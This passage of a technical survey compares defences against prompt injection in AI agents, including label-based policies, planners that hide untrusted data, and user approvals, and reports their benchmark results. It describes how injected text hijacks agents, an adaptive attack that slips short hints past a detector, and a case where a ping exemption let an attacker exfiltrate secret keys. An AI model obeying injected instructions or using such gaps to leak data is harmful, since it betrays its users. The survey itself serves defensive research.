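| Tool filtering | 20 | not tested |
| Variables only | 0 | 0 |
| FIDES | 21 | 0 |

Tool filtering is a simpler defence in which a model picks the tools that the user's request needs and the software removes the rest. It did about as well as FIDES without policy checks. In that version of FIDES, the planner could open a variable, read the attacker's text and continue. The variables-only planner can't open variables, so it resisted every injection even without checks.

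Costa and colleagues corrected these counts by hand. AgentDojo's own scoring found 20 successful attacks on the basic planner with policy checks and three on FIDES with checks. Some of these were calls that the policy had blocked. In other cases the attacker reached the goal, but Costa and colleagues did not count it because the policy allowed the action, such as posting a harmless Slack message without a link. The zeros therefore mean only that no attack broke the policy.

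The next table shows the percentage of user tasks that GPT-4o completed when nobody was attacking. The averages give the four environments equal weight.

| Planner | Office workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Basic, no policy checks | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 | 84.3 |
| Basic, with checks | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 | 41.9 |
| Variables only, with checks | 48.0 | 44.0 | 56.3 | 35.2 | 45.9 |
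| FIDES, no checks | 63.5 | 50.0 | 65.0 | 63.8 | 60.6 |
| FIDES, with checks | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 | 50.0 |

Adding policy checks to a basic planner halved the number of tasks it completed. FIDES with the same checks completed 8 percentage points more, but still 34 points fewer than the agent without a defence. If every task counts equally, FIDES does slightly better, because the workspace has 40 of the 97 tasks. Completion rates are then 82% without a defence, 41% for the basic planner with checks and 52% for FIDES with checks.

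With policy checks on, FIDES completed 34 points fewer tasks than the undefended agent when using GPT-4o, and 23 points fewer when using o1. Costa and colleagues describe the loss as modest, and report in their introduction that hiding data reduces utility by only 6.3%. That figure is for o1 with policy checks off, and their results section gives 23.7% for GPT-4o under the same conditions. Without the checks, FIDES let 21 injections through.

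The gap narrows under attack, because a hijacked agent often fails to complete its user's task. The undefended GPT-4o agent's average task completion fell from 84% to 72%, while FIDES with checks stayed at 50%.

In the travel environment, the basic planner with checks did much better than FIDES. Many travel tasks use tools that the policy allows in an untrusted conversation if no private data leaks, and none of these tasks leaks any. The checks therefore blocked little, while FIDES required GPT-4o to work with variables, which it often mishandled.

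### Intended blocks and model errors

A better model won't help with a task that the policy is meant to block. For example, if a banking task tells the agent to make a payment by following the instructions in a file, reading the file makes the conversation untrusted and the policy blocks the payment. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* mentions a similar case, in which an agent has to follow external documentation. Such an agent can continue only if the policy makes an exception or a person approves the action.

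Other tasks failed because the model made mistakes. GPT-4o confused variable names and made needless calls that made it lose the trusted label. It could write good questions for the quarantined model and use the answers correctly, but did so inconsistently.

Costa and colleagues' classification of the tasks suggests that most of FIDES's failures with GPT-4o were unintended, although they concluded the opposite after examining the failed tasks. They say that FIDES should ideally complete every data-independent task under their policies, meaning every task that one fixed sequence of calls can solve. Only 20 of the 97 tasks are data-dependent, yet FIDES failed about 47. Even if the policy blocked all 20, more than half of the failures must have other causes.

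This table compares the share of tasks that FIDES should ideally complete with what it achieved with policy checks on. All figures are percentages.

| Environment | Needs only variables | Also needs a quarantined model | Data-dependent | Ideal for FIDES | GPT-4o | o1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Office workspace | 47.5 | 47.5 | 5.0 | 95.0 | 59.0 | 64.5 |
| Travel | 0.0 | 90.0 | 10.0 | 90.0 | 41.0 | 68.0 |
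| Banking | 18.7 | 37.5 | 43.8 | 56.2 | 52.5 | 56.2 |
| Slack | 19.0 | 38.1 | 42.9 | 57.1 | 47.6 | 54.3 |

In banking and Slack, o1 nearly reached the ideal figure, so most of the remaining loss comes from the policy. It was 30 points short in the workspace environment and 22 in travel, so a better model could probably complete many more tasks there under the same rules. Switching from GPT-4o to o1 raised the average completion rate from 50% to 61% for FIDES with checks, but only from 42% to 44% for the basic planner with checks. FIDES benefits more because its planner has to work out how to use data it can't see.

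An agent can exceed the ideal figures because AgentDojo gives credit for lucky guesses. Every travel task requires reading untrusted data, yet the variables-only planner completed 44% of them with GPT-4o and 4% with o1. GPT-4o sometimes recommended the right hotel without having seen any ratings. In a banking task, it was supposed to find the price of a New Year's gift and picked the only transaction dated 1 January. Some of GPT-4o's successes with FIDES may also have been guesses, and most users would not want an agent that handles their money to guess.

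### Finer rules on the same benchmark

*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) repeated part of this test with separate software, called FORGE. FORGE records which earlier messages each tool call may depend on and checks the call against a set of rules. The researchers applied FIDES's policy to AgentDojo's ordinary GPT-4o agent, which has no variables to hide data in, so the result is comparable with the basic planner's. They also tested their own policy, based on where data came from.

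In every row of the table, the software also repeated the user's request after each batch of tool results. The attack was the same fixed template that Costa and colleagues used.

| Added defence | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed under attack | Attacks succeed | Mean time per run |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 83.7% | 72.5% | 14.1% | 5.93 s |
| Tool filtering | 73.4% | 69.5% | 3.1% | not reported |
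| FIDES's policy | 33.2% | 34.4% | 0.6% | 10.18 s |
| FORGE's own policy | 62.5% | 63.8% | 0.9% | 7.70 s |

FIDES's policy lowered the ordinary agent's task completion by 50 points here, somewhat more than the 41 points calculated from Costa and colleagues' results with every task weighted equally. Researchers who implement the same policy can choose different labels and rules, so an exact match would be surprising. In both tests, label checks alone kept an agent that reads everything from finishing at least half of the tasks it could otherwise finish.

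FORGE's own policy checks each action separately, looking at whether the user asked for the effect and whether the destination or target comes from an acceptable source. An agent that has read a stranger's email can therefore still message a colleague the user named in the request. The policy recovered 29 points, and attacks succeeded only slightly more often. But somebody has to write suitable rules for each kind of action, and the researchers did not test the policy with an attack designed to find gaps in them.

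On these figures, tool filtering seems to offer the best trade-off, since it stopped most of the attacks and lowered task completion by only 10 points, though the 3.1% probably understates the risk. The filter selects tools from the user's request alone, so an attacker cannot add one to the list but can choose a goal that the remaining tools can achieve. If Alex asks for a summary by email, the filter has to keep the email tool, and an injection can use it to send the inbox elsewhere. AgentDojo doesn't test attacks that adapt in this way, because its goals are fixed.

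Enforcing rules can also help an agent complete tasks. In simulated customer service for an airline and a shop, Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview completed on average 81.5% of the airline tasks with FORGE and 74.7% without it. In the shop, the rates were 87.4% with FORGE and 86.3% without it. The rules came from the companies' terms, such as when a customer may cancel a booking, so a call that broke one was usually a mistake. FORGE blocked the call and explained why, which let the agent correct itself. A label policy is different because many of the calls it blocks are what the user wanted.

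### Results on models from 2026

Zhou and colleagues compared CaMeL with ELBA, the system in which an agent writes Haskell programs that must pass a type check. They tested both on AgentDojo's 21 Slack tasks with four models: Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.4. The table shows the results without attacks, totalled across the four models.

| System | Tasks completed without policies | Tasks completed with policies |
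| --- | --- | --- |
| CaMeL | 61 of 84 (73%) | 20 of 84 (24%) |
| ELBA | 64 of 84 (76%) | 37 of 84 (44%) |

With policies on, ELBA completed almost twice as many tasks as CaMeL, partly because its agents can read some data and then write another program, whereas CaMeL's planner has to allow for everything in advance. But no model completed more than ten of the 21 tasks (48%) with ELBA's policies on, while FIDES with o1 had completed 54% of the Slack tasks more than a year earlier. ELBA and FIDES use different policies, so these results can't be used to rank them, but they suggest that better models alone will not remove the loss of completed tasks.

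The policies showed no security benefit in the same tests, because every model resisted all 105 attack scenarios without them. Zhou and colleagues therefore simulated a worst case for ELBA. Whenever a part of the agent that reads outside data came across the attacker's text, the software replaced that part's instructions with the text, as if the hijacking had already succeeded. Over seven runs of the benchmark, 16% to 42% of injections achieved the attacker's goal without policies, depending on the model, and none of 2,940 did with them. In these runs, the models completed 67% to 76% of user tasks without policies and 40% to 48% with them.

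The simulation does not measure how often real attackers would take over the model. Against a weak, fixed attack, the policies only reduce the number of tasks the agent completes. They are worth having if an adaptive attacker can sometimes take over the model, as happened with every model in the tests on browser agents.

*Twin Agent* avoids most of the loss in completed tasks by giving up the security guarantee. An "Explore Agent" reads untrusted data but can't take privileged actions. It sends hints of at most 100 or 200 characters to a "Safe Agent", which can act but never sees the data. A detector checks each hint before the Safe Agent receives it. The defence depends on it being hard for an attacker to write a successful injection that is short enough to fit in a hint and also gets past the detector.

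| Benchmark and model | Defence | Tasks completed | Attacks succeed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Software repairs, GPT-5.2 | none | 61.2% | 97.0% |
| Software repairs, GPT-5.2 | two agents, no hints | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Software repairs, GPT-5.2 | Twin Agent | 62.5% | 0.0% |
| AgentDojo, Gemini 2.5 Flash | none | 61.9% | 41.5% |
| AgentDojo, Gemini 2.5 Flash | CaMeL | 30.9% | 0.0% |
| AgentDojo, Gemini 2.5 Flash | Twin Agent | 62.9% | 0.1% |

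The 0% for two agents without hints is expected because the agent that edits the code never learns which bug to fix. CaMeL's figure is a little low because the researchers allowed it three attempts at writing a program instead of ten. Its developers had reported about 35% with ten attempts.

Twin Agent completed about as many tasks overall as the undefended agent, but on Slack it completed 66.7%, compared with 90.5% without the defence. An adaptive attack on the software repairs succeeded in 11 of 232 cases, or 4.7%. The attackers optimised a short malicious hint and planted an instruction that made the Explore Agent copy it out. When the researchers reran the 11 cases five times each, none succeeded again, so luck played a part, but an attacker who can file many bug reports could still succeed.

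An agent can also complete blocked tasks if a person approves the calls. When Kolluri and colleagues let a simulated user approve them, FIDES with o4-mini completed 75.7% of tasks and their own agent, Prudentia, completed 73.2%, but approvals take up the user's time.

### Ways to slow label creep

Developers could also divide a task among several agents, so that what one agent reads doesn't restrict the others. *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, published in November 2026, used a simulation without a language model to estimate how much this helps. Each task is a random network of tool calls, usually 20, in which some calls need the results of others. The software assigns the calls to between 5 and 20 agents and marks some calls as sensitive.

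An agent that makes a sensitive call, or receives or forwards anything with a sensitive label, keeps that label until the end of the task. The simulation then measures

utility loss = tool calls that introduce or run under a sensitive label / all tool calls.

The researchers compared nine ways of connecting the agents, including a ring, a hierarchy, a star where everything passes through one central agent, and a mesh where every agent can contact every other. They also calculated the loss for an ideal network with exactly the direct connections the task needs.

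Better-connected networks lost less utility. The rank correlation between utility loss and density, the share of possible connections that exist, was as strong as −0.96, where −1 means exactly opposite rankings. The correlation between utility loss and the average number of steps between agents reached 0.87. Both correlations arise because every agent that forwards a message picks up its label. With four sensitive calls out of 20, the star network lost about 5 percentage points more than the ideal network, the hierarchy about 4 and the ring about 3.

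Using more agents also reduced the loss, because each one read less. But somebody has to monitor the connections between agents, and a mesh has 10 connections with five agents and 190 with twenty. Giving all the sensitive tools to a few agents helped in every network tested. For example, a company could let one agent handle all the banking data and keep that data away from the agent that writes to customers.

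These results can guide design, but they don't predict how many tasks a real system would lose. The simulation counts calls made under a sensitive label, whether or not a policy would block them, and a real task can fail because of a single blocked call. The correlations come from only nine networks, and real tasks are not random. The connections also matter less than the number of sensitive calls. If four of 20 calls are sensitive, the loss is at least 20% even in the ideal network, and the star network adds 5 percentage points.

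Another approach keeps only the labels of inputs that influenced a tool call. *Sightline* (2026) estimates this influence by examining the model. With an agent based on Qwen3-8B, it removed half of the unnecessary labels but had misses in 3.9% of episodes. Under a policy like that of FIDES, it stopped all 34 attack calls in the test. This result is encouraging, but the sample is small. A method that let through 5% of such calls would still have a 17% chance of stopping all 34. Like NeuroTaint, *Sightline* relies on estimates, which an adaptive attacker could try to distort.

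### Time and tokens

Checking a rule takes almost no time. FORGE's median check took less than a millisecond with 32 agents running at once. The delays come from extra queries to the model, for instance when an agent tries another approach after a blocked call. This may explain why runs took 72% longer on average with FIDES's policy than without a policy, but only 30% longer with FORGE's own policy, which let agents finish far more tasks.

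Designs that keep untrusted text away from the planner need extra queries even when the software blocks nothing. FIDES has to query the quarantined model about hidden data, and it sends questions and makes tool calls one at a time. Costa and colleagues did not optimise it for speed, and suggest batching the questions and running tool calls in parallel. ELBA takes about three times as long as CaMeL, mainly because its agents query the model again after reading data. Retries after failed type checks account for only 3.4% of its running time. Twin Agent costs about twice as much per software repair as the undefended agent when hints are limited to 50 or 100 characters.

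## Releasing data on purpose and asking the user

Alex may ask the agent to send Marco the sales figures early, or to install a program by following the instructions on the developer's website. A strict label policy blocks both requests. Better planning alone does not help, because the first task requires sending private data to a new reader and the second requires following untrusted instructions.

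Giving Marco the figures is a declassification, because confidential data reaches someone who could not read it before. Following the web page is an endorsement, because the agent treats untrusted text as a reason to act. A mistaken declassification reveals the data the agent sends, but a mistaken endorsement may let an attacker use any tool the agent has.

### Four questions and an installation page

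In 2009 the computer scientists Andrei Sabelfeld and David Sands grouped ways of controlling declassification by what information a system releases, who controls the release, where in the system it happens, and when. In Marco's case, Alex (who) could release the quarterly totals (what) in one email to Marco's address (where), once, this afternoon (when).

The label {Alex, Priya} lists who may read the figures, but not who may add a reader. Alex's approval is therefore enough only if Alex has the authority to release Priya's figures.

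The same questions apply to endorsement, and they are harder to answer for the installation page. Suppose the page lists five commands, one of which downloads a script and runs it.

- **What?** Alex could endorse the five commands exactly as they appear. But Alex hasn't seen the script, and its owner can change it at any time.
- **Who?** The website can't vouch for itself. Alex can, but may not understand the commands, so a company might leave the decision to an administrator.
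- **Where?** On a separate machine without company files or passwords, a malicious command can do much less harm.
- **When?** The endorsement should end with the installation. Otherwise the page could still influence the agent when it next opens Alex's inbox.

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* compares instructions an agent finds during a task to code a web page loads while running. Browsers let a site's owner restrict where scripts may come from, and they confine embedded content to a frame with fewer permissions. Agents need similar limits on new instructions. For the installation, where the commands run matters most, because software can enforce a separate machine's limits even if Alex misjudges the commands.

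### Regenerating an answer from fewer sources

Some blocked calls don't need an exception, because the label is stricter than necessary. In Alex's inbox, for example, an agent that has read Marco's email can't thank Priya for her figures without asking Alex.

For such cases, Shoaib Ahmed Siddiqui and colleagues proposed in 2024 that software estimate which inputs influenced the answer, remove the others from the context and have the model write the answer again. Without Marco's email in the context, the new reply has the label {Alex, Priya}, so the agent can send it to Priya.

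This method is safer than relabelling the original text based on estimated influence, because it writes the answer again. If the estimate is wrong, the new reply may be worse, but it can't repeat anything from an email that is no longer in the model's input. A small leak remains, because the software used Marco's email when deciding to leave it out. The decision to send a reply may also depend on the full conversation, so if the policy requires that decision to be trusted, the software has to regenerate it too.

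This method can't help when the task needs the restricted source. The agent can't tell Marco the figures without Priya's email, or install the program without its instructions. Zhang (2026) rejects the method altogether in *Agent libOS*, which describes a runtime that controls what agents may do. The runtime never drops a label merely because the model seems to have ignored part of its context.

### Exceptions for a single call

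Agent libOS keeps its labels strict but lets a person approve a one-time release. The release applies to one exact payload and one recipient. It records the versions of the source data, their labels and a deadline, so it covers all four of Sabelfeld and Sands's questions.

If Alex approves a message to Marco and the agent then changes a figure or adds a recipient, the approval no longer applies. The data keeps its label, so a second message with the same figures needs a new release. If a crash leaves it unclear whether the message went out, the system treats the release as used and doesn't resend the message automatically.

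These releases cover only secrecy. An operation can require data of a minimum integrity level, and a release can't waive that requirement. If installing the program from the web page had such a requirement, the operator would have to grant a special permission to raise the page's integrity label. The memory tools that Agent libOS gives its model can't request this change.

In Zhang's tests, all 33 scripted tasks passed their safety checks, as did 12 runs of longer workflows with a real model. These tests are too small to show how often the system would fail in use.

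APPA, which Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues (2026), in *APPA*, describe, also limits an approval to one exact call. It adds a search for ways to continue after a block. Reading more data can't help when the conversation is too private or too untrusted for a call, because each new source can only tighten the label. APPA therefore looks for other steps that the operator has allowed:

- completing a missing earlier step that the policy requires;
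- obtaining a ruling on the call from an authority, which can be a person, a fixed rule or another model;
- processing the data with an approved program, such as one that removes personal details;
- reading the data in a "child branch", so that the main conversation never becomes restricted.

A child branch is a copy of the conversation that starts with the same label. The main agent sets the format of the branch's answer beforehand, and the format cannot include free text. The branch might open a public bug report, become untrusted as a result, and return a ticket number, a severity and the name of a component. The software then discards the branch, but this does not undo any emails it sent or files it deleted.

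As with the typed answers in FIDES, an attacker can still make the branch return a false severity, so the operator must decide whether the main agent may trust that value. A branch that reads the installation page could return which of several known versions to install, but it couldn't pass on the page's commands.

Before a call runs, APPA also checks the label that the call would produce. One tool in Kravchenko and colleagues' tests reads a confidential ledger and emails it to an outsider in a single step. If the software checked only the conversation's label before the call, it would find nothing private and allow the email.

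On Bench-Corp, its developers' own set of 20 long office tasks, APPA completed 87% to 91% of runs across three models, depending on the model and prompt, and no attack succeeded. With GPT-5.6 Luna, completion fell from 88% to 56.5% without child branches, and to 35% without the suggested ways to recover. Attacks still failed in both cases, so the blocking rules provide the security, while these features help APPA complete many more runs.

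On AgentThreatBench, an existing benchmark of 24 tasks, APPA completed 64% to 77% of runs, and again no attack succeeded. These results come from repeated runs of only 44 task designs, and the attacks were not optimised against APPA.

APPA beat two versions of FIDES by a wide margin on Bench-Corp. The result is weak evidence about FIDES itself, because Kravchenko and colleagues wrote the policies for both versions and left out several of the benchmark's rules, such as those about exact recipients and the order of steps.

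### Planning to need fewer approvals

Approving calls one at a time is precise, but a task may need many approvals. Kolluri and colleagues give the example of an untrusted email that lists ten jobs, each of which requires a trusted action. The user has to approve ten calls if the agent just reads the email, but only has to answer once if the user endorses the email first.

The Prudentia agent chooses between these options whenever it needs to open a hidden variable. If it only has to report the contents to the user, it opens the variable without asking and accepts the untrusted label. If it expects to take consequential actions afterwards, it can ask for endorsement.

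The saving requires a broader decision from the user. Once the user endorses an email, Prudentia trusts the whole text, including an eleventh instruction that the user overlooked. Text hidden on the installation page could become trusted in the same way.

Prudentia has no similar shortcut for declassifying private data. Kolluri and colleagues argue that the decision to release it depends on the situation, so the agent asks the user about each call.

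They measure how much an agent depends on its user with

TCR@k = tasks completed with at most k approvals / all tasks.

TCR@0 is therefore the share of tasks the agent completes alone. The table shows results for GPT-5 on AgentDojo's 97 tasks, without attacks. The simulated user approves every request.

| Agent | Approvals across completed tasks | TCR@0 | TCR@1 | Unlimited approvals |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
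| Asks before every consequential action | 52.0 | 35.1% | 63.2% | 72.3% |
| Asks only when a call breaks a label rule | 40.4 | 43.4% | 66.2% | 72.3% |
| FIDES | 41.3 | 57.1% | 72.7% | 78.9% |
| Prudentia | 7.3 | 72.7% | 79.5% | 80.0% |

The first two agents plan in the same way and differ only in when they ask the user for approval. Asking only about broken rules reduced the number of approvals by 22% with GPT-5, and by 29% to 34% with three older models. Prudentia's planning reduced it far more. Without any approvals, Prudentia completed about as many tasks as the first agent did with unlimited approvals.

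How Prudentia compares with FIDES depends on the model. With GPT-4o, Prudentia needed three times as many approvals, completed fewer tasks without asking the user, and cost roughly twice as much to run.

The approval counts understate the burden on a real user because they leave out failed tasks. Kolluri and colleagues found that in most failed runs, the agent kept trying calls that broke the policy. They expect a user to notice and stop the agent, but the user would have to deal with some of the resulting approval requests first.

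### SPIDES and browser agents

Label rules are harder to apply in a browser because the effect of a click depends on where it lands. *SPIDES* (Zverev, Kim and colleagues, October 2026) proposes rules that depend on which website the agent is acting on.

The user lists the websites whose operators they trust. Those operators add labels to the parts of their pages, so that a shop can mark its prices as trusted, its customers' reviews as untrusted and a saved card number as readable only by the user and the shop. Everything on other websites counts as untrusted and public. SPIDES hides data from the planner by the same test as FIDES, and then applies these rules:

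- The agent may always read a page.
- Clicking, opening an address or submitting a form on a trusted website requires a trusted action, because the user may have an account there.
- The same actions on other websites, and typing without submitting anywhere, require either a trusted action or a permitted flow.
- The agent may never run its own code in a page.

If an action fails the rule, SPIDES asks the user.

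To test this, Zverev and colleagues built MicroNet, a set of 28 linked websites with labels on every element. It has 56 ordinary tasks, 22 of which require moving data between websites, and 56 attacks. They ran each test five times with five models and compared SPIDES with two earlier defences. SOPGuard asks the user before the agent sends data from one website to another. UCM hides untrusted text from the planner, lets through only answers of a restricted type, and never asks the user.

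To simulate a worst case, the test software replaces the model's next actions with the attacker's whenever the model reads the attacker's instructions. In six attacks that use false data instead of instructions, the model chooses its own actions. The table gives overall rates calculated from the published results for each type of task and attack.

| Model | Tasks completed: no defence | SPIDES | SOPGuard | UCM | Attacks succeed: no defence | SOPGuard |
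| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 91.1% | 86.1% | 93.2% | 67.5% | 95.7% | 57.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 88.2% | 77.1% | 85.7% | 42.9% | 95.0% | 58.2% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 58.2% | 67.1% | 58.2% | 48.9% | 57.5% | 53.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 68.9% | 69.3% | 66.1% | 58.2% | 71.8% | 65.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 88.9% | 82.1% | 90.0% | 56.1% | 92.5% | 73.2% |

No attack succeeded against SPIDES. Between 4.6% and 6.8% of attacks succeeded against UCM, and all of these used false data. A modified UCM that keeps free-text answers hidden also stopped every attack.

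SPIDES lowered task completion by 5 to 11 percentage points with three of the models. With the two Claude Opus models, task completion was at least as high as with no defence, partly because SPIDES hid from the planner some passwords and phishing messages that the provider's safety filters would otherwise have blocked.

With every model, SPIDES also completed at least 92% of the 15 tasks where the right action depends on hidden data. This result may overstate how well it handles such tasks, because the benchmark used only a "negative" version of each, presumably one where the agent should find that no action is needed.

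Under default settings, SPIDES asked for an average of 1.84 approvals per completed task, and SOPGuard asked for 0.22. SOPGuard asks for fewer because it provides less protection. In one attack, a private message tells the agent to copy the user's recovery email address into a public profile on the same social network. No data leaves the website, so SOPGuard never asked for approval, and the attack succeeded in all 25 runs. SPIDES stopped it in all 25. Its confidentiality labels distinguish only between websites, so they would let the agent type the address into the profile form. But SPIDES hides the untrusted message from the planner, and an agent that opens the message needs the user's approval to click "Save changes".

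SOPGuard can also ask for approval needlessly. In one harmless task, the agent has to find a product on one website and look it up on another. SOPGuard requested 33 approvals in 25 runs, while SPIDES requested nine, all in four runs.

For a fairer comparison, Zverev and colleagues made the other defences request approval wherever they would otherwise offer less protection than SPIDES. They counted the tasks each defence completed within a given number of approvals. With a limit of eight approvals, SPIDES completed more tasks than either SOPGuard or UCM with every model, and it generally led at low limits. A user who wants SPIDES's level of protection therefore answers fewer requests with SPIDES than with SOPGuard plus the added requests, although ordinary SOPGuard interrupts the user less.

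The researchers labelled their own websites for this study, so no real website had to supply labels. They argue that website operators could add labels much as they already add descriptions for screen readers. Until many do, a user who trusts an unlabelled website gets little protection there, because SPIDES treats unlabelled parts of a trusted site as trusted and public.

### The ideal user

Zverev and colleagues assume a user who always gives the right answer. The simulated user approved every request in the tests without attacks, and in the attack tests it refused every request that the attacker had influenced. For the attacks with false data, another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, judged whether the attacker had influenced the request. The completion rates and the absence of successful attacks therefore depend on a user who can tell harmless requests from malicious ones.

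Real users are less reliable. Many Claude Desktop users switch to "Always Allow" and stop watching. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* links two of the eleven real attacks it analyses to human error. Microsoft writes that routine approval makes people less vigilant, and Kolluri and colleagues say the same of frequent security prompts.

Most of the evidence for such fatigue comes from outside AI. Kolluri and colleagues cite older studies of how people respond to warnings, and Kravchenko and colleagues cite a 2013 field study of browser warnings. None of the three agent studies tested real users, so they don't measure how many malicious requests people would approve or how quickly their attention would fade.

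A user who is asked to approve requests works much like a detector, and repeated attempts help the attacker here too. A user who wrongly approves 5% of malicious requests has a 64% chance of approving at least one of twenty, if the decisions are independent.

Harmless approval requests also make malicious ones harder to notice. At 1.84 approvals per task, someone who gives an agent 50 tasks a day would answer about 92 requests, almost all of them harmless. At Prudentia's rate with GPT-5, roughly 0.09 per completed task, the same person would answer about five. The two systems did different tasks, so we can't use these rates to rank them, but the difference shows how much planning could reduce the number of requests.

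Requests could also help users more by showing where untrusted data came from and who would gain access to private data. Software computes the labels, so these details don't rely on the model's account. Kolluri and colleagues warn that an attacker may still influence other text in the request, and they leave the design of a safe dialog to future work.

Developers who make an agent ask before every consequential action usually exempt actions that seem harmless, so this approach may not be safer than asking only when an action would break a rule. Claude Code required approval for many shell commands that could send data out, but mistakenly exempted `ping`, which checks whether another computer is reachable. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes how an attacker used this exemption to steal secret keys by making the agent put them in the address that `ping` looked up. A permitted-flow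 rule on all shell commands would have blocked the call because it carried the keys.

If an agent asks before every consequential action, a user who reads the requests can catch a payment of the wrong amount or a mistaken file deletion, even when the action passes every label check. Kolluri and colleagues accept that label checks can replace human approval only as a defence against attacks. An agent should therefore still ask before actions that are hard or impossible to undo, even when no rule is broken.
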